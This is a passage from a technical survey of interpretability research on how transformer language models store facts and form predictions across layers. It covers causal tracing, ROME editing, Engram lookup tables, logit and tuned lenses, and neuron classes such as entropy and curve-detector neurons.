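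Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced a different test, causal tracing, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022):

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the outputs of all its components.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the subject's embeddings, so that it no longer gives the right answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved output, and measure how much of the right answer's probability comes back.

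In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token ("Needle") in the first half of the layers brought back much of the probability.

A follow-up by Geva, Bastings and colleagues, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), fitted this into a three-step account. First, early MLPs add many facts about the subject to the vector at "Needle", whether or not they are needed to complete the prompt. Next, attention brings information about the relation to the prompt's last position. Finally, later attention heads extract the matching attribute, "Seattle", from the vector at "Needle". The first step has become the standard view, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cites it as evidence that MLPs are mainly responsible for factual connections. But the 2023 study also found that the heads in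 the last step often encode links between subjects and attributes in their own matrices, so even in this account attention stores some of the facts.

### Editing a fact

Meng and colleagues used their result to change what a model recalls. Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), also treats an MLP as a key-value memory, but in a different sense. The key is now the full list of neuron activations $a$ at the subject's last token, and the value is the MLP's whole output, $aW$, where $W$ holds the output weights. To make the MLP produce a new output $v^*$ for this subject, the simplest change is

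$$W' = W + \frac{a^{T}(v^* - aW)}{a \cdot a}$$

Multiplying by $a$ confirms that $aW' = v^*$. Any subject whose activations are at right angles to $a$ gets the same output as before. ROME adds statistics about typical activations to the formula so that the edit disturbs other facts less. One such edit makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit changes the output weights of every neuron that is active for the subject, so its success doesn't imply that any single neuron holds the fact.

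An edit can override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it, so a successful edit doesn't show where the fact was. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared causal tracing with editing success, layer by layer. Tracing gave almost no indication of which layer was best to edit, and edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little.

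In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu, Liu and colleagues objected to calling what MLPs store "knowledge". They showed that the methods used to find and edit neurons for facts could also find and edit neurons for grammar, such as the agreement between "this" or "these" and the following noun. If editing a fact changed the model's belief and not just a wording, the change should carry over to equivalent statements, but it often did not. They concluded that MLPs store complex patterns of text, and that these patterns do not amount to knowledge.

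### Causal tracing beyond GPT

Most of this work used GPT models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tests on 17 models from four families. In GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs at the subject's last token again brought back much of the right answer's probability. In Qwen models, restoring early attention outputs did so too.

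A second test pointed back to the MLPs. Choe and colleagues restored the vector at the subject's last token but left one component's output in its noisy state. The table shows how much of the recovery this removed, using for each component the layer where its effect was most concentrated:

| Model | Attention left noisy | MLP left noisy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
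| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

Choe and colleagues suspected that information was flowing around the affected attention layer, so in a third test they set a component's output at the subject's last token to zero in five consecutive layers. They then counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens still related to the subject. In most Qwen models, zeroing early attention greatly reduced this count, and the researchers concluded that these models store many facts in attention.

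The tests don't rule out a simpler explanation. Early attention also combines the words in the subject's name. Without it, the vector at "Needle" gets no information from "Space", so the MLPs look up the wrong subject. The third test would show a drop under either explanation. The results also varied within model families. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 behaved like Qwen, and one of the distilled Qwen models gave inconsistent results.

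### Why MLPs learn word associations first

After "Madrid is located in", the word "the" is a reasonable guess from "in" alone, but predicting "Spain" also requires "Madrid". Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, call the first kind of prediction a distributional association and the second in-context reasoning. By this definition, recalling a fact counts as reasoning because it combines a subject with a relation.

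They trained two-layer transformers on artificial texts in which the two kinds compete. Each text has its own "correct" character, which follows a trigger character half the time. Otherwise, the trigger is followed by a filler character that is the same in every text. To predict the correct character, the model has to find it earlier in the text with an induction head. Predicting the filler only requires a fixed association with the trigger.

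The trained model correctly gave the filler a probability of about 0.5. When Chen and colleagues removed the second layer's MLP, the model predicted the correct character with a probability of about 0.98. The MLP had stored the filler, and the attention head had learned to attend to correct characters and skip the fillers.

They explain this split by the noise in the gradients, using a simplified model with one layer. Suppose it takes one training step on $m$ texts, with $N$ possible characters and a filler share of $\alpha$. The signal is how strongly each part of the model then favours the filler, and the error comes from the random choice of texts. Leaving out constants and a smaller term:

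| Part | Signal | Error |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | $\alpha$ | $\sqrt{\ln N / m}$ |
| Attention | $\alpha / N$ | $\ln N / m$ |

The MLP's signal stands out once $m$ exceeds about $\ln N$, while attention's does so only once $m$ exceeds about $N$. The MLP needs a smaller $m$ because at the last position it always reads the trigger, so every text moves the same weights in the same direction. Untrained attention averages over the whole text, which spreads its signal over all $N$ characters. By the time attention has a clear signal, the MLP already predicts the filler, and the model mainly has the correct character left to learn.

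This gives MLPs an early advantage in storing associations, but attention can store them too. When Chen and colleagues trained a model without MLPs, the attention layer's value matrix stored the filler instead. Elhage and colleagues' models, which also had no MLPs, had learned phrases such as "keep in mind".

In Pythia-1B, a language model trained on ordinary text, Chen and colleagues simplified some MLP matrices by keeping only their strongest directions. After "Madrid is located in", the probability of "the" fell from 0.50 to 0.03, and the probability of "Spain" rose from 0.08 to 0.30. They also tested both models on 100 sentences like "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to". At training step 14,000, the right name was 2.3 times as probable as "the" in the full model and 12.3 times as probable in the simplified one. Consistent with these results, Pythia began to predict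 "the" after about 10 training steps but could solve the name task only after about 2,000.

These results don't show that "Spain" is stored outside the MLPs, because the remaining MLP weights could still supply it. The simplification also removes useful information. On school-level maths problems, it raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1% when the prompt contained one worked example. With eight examples, it slightly lowered Phi-3's accuracy and reduced Llama 3.1 8B's from 56.0% to 53.8%.

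### Moving lookup out of the MLP

If MLPs spend much of their effort on looking things up, an actual table could do that part more cheaply. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, built one for a mixture-of-experts model from DeepSeek and named it Engram. At "York" in "in New York", it works like this:

1. Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, "New York" and "in New York", and ignores differences such as capital letters.
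2. Eight hash functions, which are fixed formulas for turning a phrase into a row number, pick a row from each of eight tables for each phrase. Two phrases can share a row in one table but are unlikely to do so in all eight.
3. The model joins these rows into one vector $e$ and compares it with the token's current vector $x$ to get a gate between 0 and 1, where $N$ is normalisation and $d$ is the length of $x$:

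$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{N(x) \cdot N(eW_K)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

4. It adds $\alpha\, eW_V$ to the residual stream, along with a small correction based on nearby positions.

The rows for "New York" can raise the logit of "City" without any previous-token head or threshold neuron. "The Duke of York" has different rows. The gate can block a row that doesn't fit the context. In practice, it opens most at the end of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

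Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion were active per token. One had 72 selectable experts per layer. The other had 55, and used the freed parameters for tables in layers 2 and 15. Higher is better except for loss:

| Test | Experts only | Experts and tables |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | 1.634 | 1.622 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
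| PopQA (facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| DROP (reading) | 55.7 | 59.0 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |

The tables improved scores on reasoning and reading tests more than on the two trivia tests, which suggests that they do more than store facts. Cheng and colleagues think the tables spare the early layers the work of recognising common phrases, which leaves more layers for everything else.

Switching off the tables in the trained model left it with only 29–44% of its scores on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. So this model relied on its tables for facts, though some of the drop may be a side effect of switching them off, as with other ablations. MLPs may still be good at storing facts, since the model trained without tables did nearly as well on TriviaQA.

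When Cheng and colleagues held a model's total size fixed, the loss was lowest with about 20–25% of the inactive parameters in lookup tables, and it rose when the share grew much beyond that. They conclude that "memory cannot replace computation". Experts evidently do something that a table of exact phrases can't. Part of it may still be lookup, but of a more flexible kind, since a neuron's key can match any text about TV shows, while a table row matches only a particular sequence of words.

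The design soon reached released models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network and 196 billion more in Engram tables. The 48 tables have about 16 million rows each and cover phrases of two, three and four tokens. According to *NGM* (2026), Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also uses hashed phrases and a gate. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) notes that DeepSeek dropped the correction from nearby positions, while a Qwen model kept it.

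Another design, STEM, puts the table inside the MLP. As *FactorEngram* (2026) explains, it replaces the up reading of each gated neuron with a stored number that depends only on the current token $t$:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(\text{gate} \cdot x) \times u_t$$

An "in New York" neuron in such a model could have a large $u_t$ for "York" and zero for most other tokens. The gate would then only have to detect "New".

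### Storing, retrieving and computing

A common summary of all this is that attention moves information and MLPs store it. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, tested the division by training small Llama-style models with some parts frozen at their random starting values. In the last row of the table, the attention weights are random numbers that don't depend on the text at all:

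| Model | Memorising random pairs | Bits stored per trainable parameter | Retrieving from the prompt | Adding ten-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything trained | 100% | 2.98 | 100% | 98.6% |
| MLPs frozen | 19% | 1.13 | 100% | not reported |
| Queries and keys frozen | 69% | 2.25 | 97% | 100% |
| Fixed random attention | 67% | 2.18 | 11% | 100% |

The first task was to memorise 262,144 random pairs, and freezing the MLPs hurt performance by far the most. Freezing them also halved the number of trainable parameters, but that can't fully explain the drop, because the model also stored less per trainable parameter. Retrieving an item from the prompt required attention that responds to the text, but not trained MLPs. These two results agree with the summary.

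But attention also contributes to memory. Freezing the queries and keys removed only 8% of the trainable parameters, yet accuracy on the random pairs fell by 31 points. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that MLPs and attention store information together.

The last column is stronger evidence against the idea that MLPs only store information. The models were trained on 50,000 sums and tested on 4,000 new ones, so they couldn't have looked up the answers. In the model with fixed attention weights, attention can only mix the tokens' vectors linearly, but carrying a digit is nonlinear (5 + 4 carries nothing, while 5 + 5 carries 1). Apart from normalisation, the only nonlinear steps in that model are its MLPs, so they must be computing the carries. Larger language models trained on ordinary text also have neurons that help to add numbers.

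## How the prediction takes shape across layers, 2020 to 2026

The residual stream has the same length at every layer, and the unembedding can turn any vector of that length into logits. A researcher can therefore apply the unembedding halfway through a model, as if the remaining layers did not exist. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and called the method the logit lens:

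$$\text{lens logit}_w = N(x_l) \cdot U_w$$

Here $x_l$ is the stream after layer $l$, $N$ is the model's final normalisation, and $U_w$ is the unembedding column of token $w$. The result is a provisional prediction at every layer. With the made-up numbers for "in New York", and a divisor of 1 throughout, the readings would be:

| Stream read after | "City" | "Minster" |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1.0 | 1.5 |
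| Attention step | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| MLP step | 3.5 | 1.5 |

"Minster" leads until the "in New York" neuron adds its output.

nostalgebraist ran the 48-layer GPT-2 on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the early guess was "oreceptor" (as in "autoreceptor", part of a nerve cell), and later layers changed it to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the guess went from "million" to a comma, though the real text continues with "billion". The first few layers often gave nonsense, the next gave words of roughly the right kind, and by the middle layers the model's final answer was usually near the top of the ranking.

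Copying took more layers. In a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, the second "plasma" became the top prediction only in the last layers. The model must have kept the word in a form that the unembedding doesn't decode, so the lens shows only part of what the stream contains.

The logit lens works because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, which tends to keep information in the same directions. If a model rotated its vectors at every layer, it could still make the same predictions, but the logit lens would produce gibberish.

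### Correcting the lens

The logit lens nearly fails on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows a prompt on which it gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often just the input token in more than half of the layers.

They also found that the lens was systematically biased. Averaged over many texts, it gave some tokens far more probability than the model's final layer did. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. On the same measure, the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits.

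Belrose and colleagues give two reasons. The logit lens treats the output of every later layer as zero, but those layers may add much the same vector on every text, and the reading then lacks that constant. The directions that carry information also drift from layer to layer. Their tuned lens corrects for both with a learned vector $b_l$ and a learned matrix $A_l$:

$$\text{tuned logit}_w = N(x_l A_l + b_l) \cdot U_w$$

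Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only $A_l$ and $b_l$ to make each layer's reading match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. These readings have much lower perplexity than the logit lens's in all the models tested.

A drawback of training a matrix to match the final answer is that the matrix can use any early clue to that answer, including clues the model has not yet used. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output on problems with an unspoken intermediate step.

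The Anthropic researchers replace the trained matrix with a measured one, which they call the Jacobian lens. They calculate how a small change to the stream at layer $l$ would change the final stream, at the same position and later ones, and average this over a thousand prompts. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens gave "spider" at the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the lens's direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6, so the model was using the "spider" representation that the lens had found.

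The new lens may not work well on every model. A LessWrong post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports that it did worse than the plain logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* predicts many false positives and recommends using the lens mainly as a source of hypotheses.

### Splitting a logit into contributions

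A lens reading lumps together everything that the layers have written so far. Because the stream is a sum, one can also split the final logit by component. The final vector consists of the embedding $e$, the output $c_h$ of every head, and every neuron's output weights $o_n$ times its activation $a_n$. The dot product with $U_w$ applies to each term separately:

$$\text{logit}_w = \frac{1}{r}\Big[\, e \cdot U_w + \sum_h c_h \cdot U_w + \sum_n a_n\,(o_n \cdot U_w)\Big]$$

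The number $r$ is the divisor of the final normalisation, whose learned scaling is merged into $U_w$. This is direct logit attribution. For Llama 3.1 8B, it gives 459,777 terms. To find out why a model prefers "City" to "Minster", one uses the difference between their two columns in place of $U_w$. In the example, the embedding then contributes −0.5, the head 0.3 and the neuron 2.2. (In DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, each term also has a weight from the connections between layers.)

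The method counts only what a component writes directly to the logits, so the head's score leaves out its larger effect through the neuron. A score can also overstate a component's importance, because later components sometimes make up for a missing one, which researchers call self-repair. Ablating a component with a large direct contribution may therefore change little.

The formula holds the divisor $r$ fixed at its value from one run, so a component's score leaves out any effect it has by changing $r$. This hardly matters for most neurons, but a few in the last layer affect the output almost entirely by changing $r$.

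### What neurons in the last layers do

The products $o_n \cdot U_w$ for every token in the vocabulary form a profile of a neuron's direct effect on the prediction. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) used these profiles to classify neurons in GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models. Prediction neurons strongly raise the logits of a few tokens and barely affect the rest, while suppression neurons strongly lower the logits of a few tokens.

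Prediction neurons appeared about halfway through the models and were most common about 85% of the way through. Suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last few layers. The Phi models had the most of both kinds, with nearly 15% prediction neurons and 25% suppression neurons per layer. All these models have ungated neurons, whose large activations are positive. A gated neuron can also have a large negative activation, which would turn a prediction neuron into a suppression neuron for that token.

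Several neurons usually affect the prediction in the same way. Lad and colleagues took the 32 most active neurons of each kind and trained simple classifiers on their activations to predict whether the next token was "ing". Classifiers that used several neurons did better than any that used one.

Entropy neurons have a profile that looks useless. Their output weights are unusually long, yet they change all logits by nearly the same amount, which leaves the probabilities alone. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how they affect the prediction:

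1. The unembedding nearly ignores some directions in the stream. In GPT-2 Small, these are about a dozen of the 768 dimensions.
2. An entropy neuron writes almost exclusively in those directions, so its direct effect on the logits is close to zero.
3. Its output still makes the final vector longer.
4. The final normalisation divides by a number that grows with this length, so everything else in the vector shrinks.
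5. All logits move closer together by the same factor. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the probabilities become more even.

Suppose the stream has length 4 and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 3 at right angles to it. The new length is 5, so the divisor rises from 1 to 1.25. The logit of "City" falls from 3.5 to 2.8 and that of "Minster" from 1.5 to 1.2. "City" is now 5 times as probable as "Minster" instead of 7.4 times. Dividing the original logits by a temperature of 1.25 would have the same effect.

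To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues set neurons to their average activation and measured the change in loss with and without freezing the divisor. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, freezing made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, freezing removed a large part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They found entropy neurons in several model families, including Llama 2 7B.

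Lower confidence can benefit a model because confidently predicting the wrong token produces a large loss. In one text, GPT-2 Small wrongly assigned a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", and an entropy neuron reduced the loss by making the prediction less confident. The same neuron slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is correct.

The neuron is also active in repeated text, where induction heads make the model very confident. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each followed by an exact copy. When they held the neuron at its average first-pass activation during the copy, the entropy of the predictions (how spread out the probabilities are) fell by up to 70%. When they made three induction heads attend only to the first token, which effectively switches them off, the neuron's activation fell almost to its first-pass level.

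Token frequency neurons adjust confidence differently, by raising or lowering each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. This moves the prediction toward or away from the overall token frequencies. One such neuron in Pythia 410M lowers common tokens and raises rare ones, yet brings the prediction closer to those frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often.

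### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues began by deleting single layers or swapping neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. When these changes were outside the first and last layers, the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. Swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that the order of some steps matters little.

Deleting the first layer, however, ruined the predictions. The last layer was also essential in Pythia, while GPT-2 mostly coped when it changed places with its neighbour. From these results and other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages:

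| Stage | Proposed work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins neighbouring tokens into words and names | Heads attend mostly to nearby tokens; the first layer is indispensable |
| Feature engineering | Builds up features of the text | Other studies can read more and more features from the stream, but the logit lens gets little closer to the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate tokens | Prediction neurons appear, and lens readings start to approach the final prediction |
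| Residual sharpening | Removes what is no longer needed and adjusts confidence | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons; MLP outputs are at their largest |

For the text "in New York", the previous-token head would belong to the first stage, and a neuron that makes "City" more likely as the next token would belong to the third. Lad and colleagues call the scheme tentative. The stages overlap, and averaging the measurements over many tokens could hide differences in timing between kinds of token.

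Later work divides the layers into different stages. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) builds on a three-stage account in which the model first mixes information between tokens, then compresses it, and finally refines the prediction. It also notes that Llama models can do a lot of mixing in their middle layers, so not every model has an early mixing stage.

### A guess refined step by step, or separate jobs?

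One interpretation of these findings is that each layer slightly refines a guess at the next token. This fits the smooth improvement of tuned-lens readings across layers and the models' tolerance of missing or swapped layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) concludes that most layers act like members of an ensemble whose contributions average out, rather than like steps that build on one another.

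*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) describes how the prediction forms across layers as "Guess-then-Refine". After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the tuned lens's top token was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with 33% for the final prediction. About 80% of those early guesses differed from the final prediction. But a lens trained to match the final prediction will predict common tokens whenever it can extract little information from the residual stream, so the early guesses may reflect the lens more than the model.

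Their next experiment supports the idea that the layers work in distinct phases, and it doesn't depend on a lens. They took the vector at the answer position from a prompt that asks whether a text is positive or negative, and put it into the same layer of a run on a multiple-choice question. When they did this in an early layer, Pythia still answered with A, B, C or D. When they did it in a layer from around the middle on, Pythia answered "positive" or "negative". Apparently, the first half of the layers narrows the output to the possible answers, and the second half selects one of them.

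Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found a similar break in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time and measured the effect on later computations. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the work of later layers, including at later tokens. Skipping one in the second half affected the current prediction but had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. Logit-lens readings began to approach the final prediction at about the same depth. The main results come from only ten maths problems, though Csordás and colleagues report similar patterns in other Llama and Qwen models.

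The clearest evidence for a sudden change comes from Anthropic's study. The researchers took sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and replaced the country's embedding with a blend of two countries' embeddings in varying proportions. In early layers, the stream reflected the blend roughly in proportion. From about 38% of the way through the model, it was close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them as the proportions changed. The Jacobian lens starts to give readable results at about the same depth. It mostly shows concepts related to the text until about 92%, and mostly the next token after that.

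So the evidence favours phases for the model as a whole, though gradual refinement fairly describes much of the second half. It is less clear whether harder predictions use more layers. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, the first token of an answer like "New York City" took more layers to emerge than the tokens after it, and words like "the" emerged earlier than nouns and verbs. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) reports that, on questions about tables, most models' predictions stabilise only 75–90% of the way through the layers. But Csordás and colleagues found that harder maths problems and questions with more steps did not shift the important computation to later layers.

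They also compared a shallow Qwen model with a deeper one by training linear maps between their layers. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the deeper model had spread the same work over more layers. In the arithmetic problems they tested, later steps of a calculation didn't happen in later layers. They concluded that the models do not build one result on another in the second half of their layers.

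Claude Opus 4.5 seems to work through arithmetic in steps across its layers. When it was given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the Jacobian lens ranked 21 highest at around 70% of the model's depth, 42 about 8% of the depth later, and 49 in the final layers. Replacing activations at those depths confirmed the order. This is one type of sum in one model, but it shows that late layers can do more than refine an existing guess.

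## Why single neurons became a unit of study, 2017 to 2024

Researchers who speak of prediction neurons or entropy neurons assume that a model's work divides up by neuron. This isn't obvious, because the 14,336 neuron activations in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B form a vector that could be described along any set of axes. There is a structural reason to prefer the neurons' own axes, along with some practical ones.

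### Why the neurons' axes are special

In the residual stream, the axes are arbitrary. Suppose we rotate everything that the heads and neurons write to the stream by a matrix $R$, and build the reverse rotation $R^T$ into every matrix $W$ that reads from it:

$$(xR)(R^T W) = xW$$

Every component then reads the same numbers as before. Once $\gamma$ is part of the next matrix, normalisation doesn't interfere, because a rotation leaves the vector's length unchanged. The rotation changes all 4,096 numbers in the stream but not the model's predictions, so the architecture gives no meaning to any single coordinate. Elhage and colleagues concluded in 2021 that it makes little sense to look for "neurons" in the stream, or in queries, keys and values.

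The same trick fails inside an MLP, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. Take two ReLU neurons whose inputs are (1, −1):

| | Input | After ReLU | Result on the original axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original axes | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Axes rotated by 45° | (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) | (1, −1) |

On the original axes, ReLU sets the −1 to 0. After the rotation, no value is negative, so ReLU changes nothing and rotating back returns the original input. Reordering ReLU neurons, or rescaling them and adjusting their output weights to match, doesn't affect what the MLP computes, but any other change of axes does. The neurons' axes are therefore a privileged basis. The same argument applies to gated neurons, because each one multiplies only its own two readings.

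ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which favors features that line up with single neurons. Suppose feature A raises the inputs to two neurons, along (1, 1), and feature B raises the first and lowers the second, along (1, −1). When only B is present, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), which is half of A plus half of B. Later layers then receive the same values as if both features were present at half strength. If each feature had its own neuron, ReLU would pass both through unchanged.

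Elhage and colleagues had two further reasons to hope that each neuron would represent a single feature. An MLP has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, and information that doesn't need the MLP can bypass it in the stream. Both should reduce the need for one neuron to represent several features. But a privileged basis only encourages features to align with neurons, and a model may still perform better when one neuron represents several unrelated features.

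### Favoured axes in the residual stream

Trained models favour some axes of the residual stream. Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) later reported such outliers in a model with 200 million parameters, in 20–60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer.

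Kurtosis measures the effect. It is high when a few values are extreme and equals 3 for a bell curve. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates of a vector should follow a bell curve. The measured kurtosis was far above 3, and randomly rotating the same vectors brought it down to almost exactly 3.

The team then tested possible causes:

1. They replaced the normalisation step with one that treats all axes alike. The outliers stayed.
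2. They rotated a trained model to see whether it relied on the limited precision of computer numbers along particular axes. Its loss hardly changed.
3. They trained a model with a fixed rotation between the stream and the layers. It did as well as the original, but the outliers now appeared along the axes on which the layers computed and not along those of the stream.

The remaining candidate was Adam, the version of gradient descent that trained the model. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's typical size. If the first gradients for two parameters are 4 and 1, plain gradient descent moves four times as far along the first parameter's axis as along the second's, while Adam moves equally far along both. The direction of Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of axes.

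Caples and Neuhaus tested this suspicion in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* by training the same 12-million-parameter model twice. With Adam, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With plain gradient descent plus momentum, it stayed near 0, though the model took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) applied Adam's method to rotated gradients, which nearly eliminated the outliers.

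The 2021 argument was right about the architecture but didn't account for the training procedure. The outliers seem to be a side effect, because the models did just as well without them. A large coordinate in the residual stream is still not a neuron, since no activation function acts on it.

### Units that come with the model

One practical reason to study neurons is that they are already part of the model. Finding other directions usually means training a second network, which reproduces the model imperfectly. Arora and colleagues add that this takes a lot of compute for anyone who wants to follow a model through training, because the second network must be updated as the model changes.

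Researchers can also read a neuron's input weights to see which tokens and earlier outputs activate it, and its output weights to see which logits it raises or lowers. They can switch it off by setting one number, its activation, to zero, without changing the other neurons in its layer.

Finally, a model has a finite list of neurons, so researchers can examine every one and report what share they were able to explain. They can't do this for directions, because there is no such list of them. But these reasons would also apply to a model whose neurons were meaningless. The argument that neurons are meaningful relies on examples, and the first famous one came from a recurrent network.

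### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte of text (roughly, the next letter). They then trained simple classifiers on the units' values to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and noticed that the classifiers relied mostly on a single unit.

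A threshold on this one unit correctly classified 92.30% of IMDB movie reviews as positive or negative, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. The unit's values formed two separate humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative reviews, and they rose and fell within a review as its tone changed.

The unit also affected the text the network generated. When Radford and colleagues held it at its positive extreme, the network generated reviews such as "Best hammock ever!" At the negative extreme, it generated complaints about broken products and wasted money, though some still included praise. They suspected the praise appeared because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

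Radford and colleagues had not trained the network to represent sentiment, and they could not explain why it did so in such a compact form. One of their guesses was that the network's gates, which act on each unit separately, encourage features to line up with units. This is an early form of the privileged-basis argument. The finding was about one unit in a network trained only on product reviews, so it didn't show that the other 4,095 units were as easy to understand.

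### Curve detectors and circuits in a vision model

A larger body of evidence came from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, argued after thousands of hours of study that most of its neurons, or in some cases other directions, were understandable. Their main example was a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at a different angle. They gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves:

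- A program that adjusts an image to activate the neuron as strongly as possible produces curves.
- The photographs that activate it most contain curves at the expected angle.
- It responds to artificial drawings of curves, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
- As a photograph rotates, the neuron's activation fades and the neuron for the next angle takes over.
- Its input weights spell out a method for finding curves.
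- Later neurons use it to detect things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
- Weights that a person sets by hand, following the same method, give similar behaviour.

The fifth argument, and the most distinctive, is based on the neuron's weights. A curve detector gets positive weights from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, and these weights are arranged along a curve. At each point, a small piece of curve running in the right direction excites the detector, and one running the opposite way inhibits it. For the seventh test, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) made neurons by hand in *Curve Circuits*, and these responded to drawn curves much as the trained ones did.

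Other circuits detect more complex objects. The network has one pathway for dog heads facing left and another for those facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. A car neuron responds to windows above wheels, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, an early example of superposition.

The photographs that activate a neuron most strongly can make it look more selective than it is, so *Curve Detectors* examined one neuron over its full range of activations. The neuron was active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. Cammarata labelled more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing the activations. Clear curves tended to produce strong activations and imperfect curves weak ones, while curves at the wrong angle produced the most negative inputs to the neuron.

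Because clear curves are rare, most of the neuron's activity still consisted of weak responses, many of them to patches that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. To weigh these responses, the study multiplied each level of activation by how often it occurs, so that a hundred activations of 1 count as much as one activation of 100. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. The study attributes the rest to labelling errors and noise, and closer inspection revealed faint curves in many of the patches not labelled as curves. This is a fairly good result for a neuron chosen as a clear case, but it leaves a lot of room for doubt about less clear neurons.

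### Reading a neuron in a language model

Researchers took most of these methods over to text. One that doesn't transfer well is adjusting the input to activate the neuron, because tokens can't change gradually the way pixels can. Here is how the others would apply to the "in New York" neuron:

1. Run the model on a large collection of text and list the passages with the highest activations. They would all end in "New York". *Exploring Llama-3-8B MLP Neurons* used such lists to find, for example, a neuron that responds to mentions of derivatives.
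2. Sample passages from the rest of the range, including weak and negative activations. These would show whether "the Duke of York" has any effect and whether the neuron also responds to something unrelated.
3. Multiply the output weights by the unembedding. "City" should score high.
4. Ablate the neuron. The logit of "City" should fall after "in New York" and stay the same in most other texts.
5. Set the activation to a high value where it would normally be zero, which researchers call steering. After "the cathedral in York", "City" should become more likely.

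The first two steps show only what correlates with the neuron's activity, while ablation and steering test what that activity causes. A neuron could respond reliably to French text and still have little influence on the predicted next token. Many early studies relied mostly on the first step, which is the most likely to mislead.

### How the strongest examples can mislead

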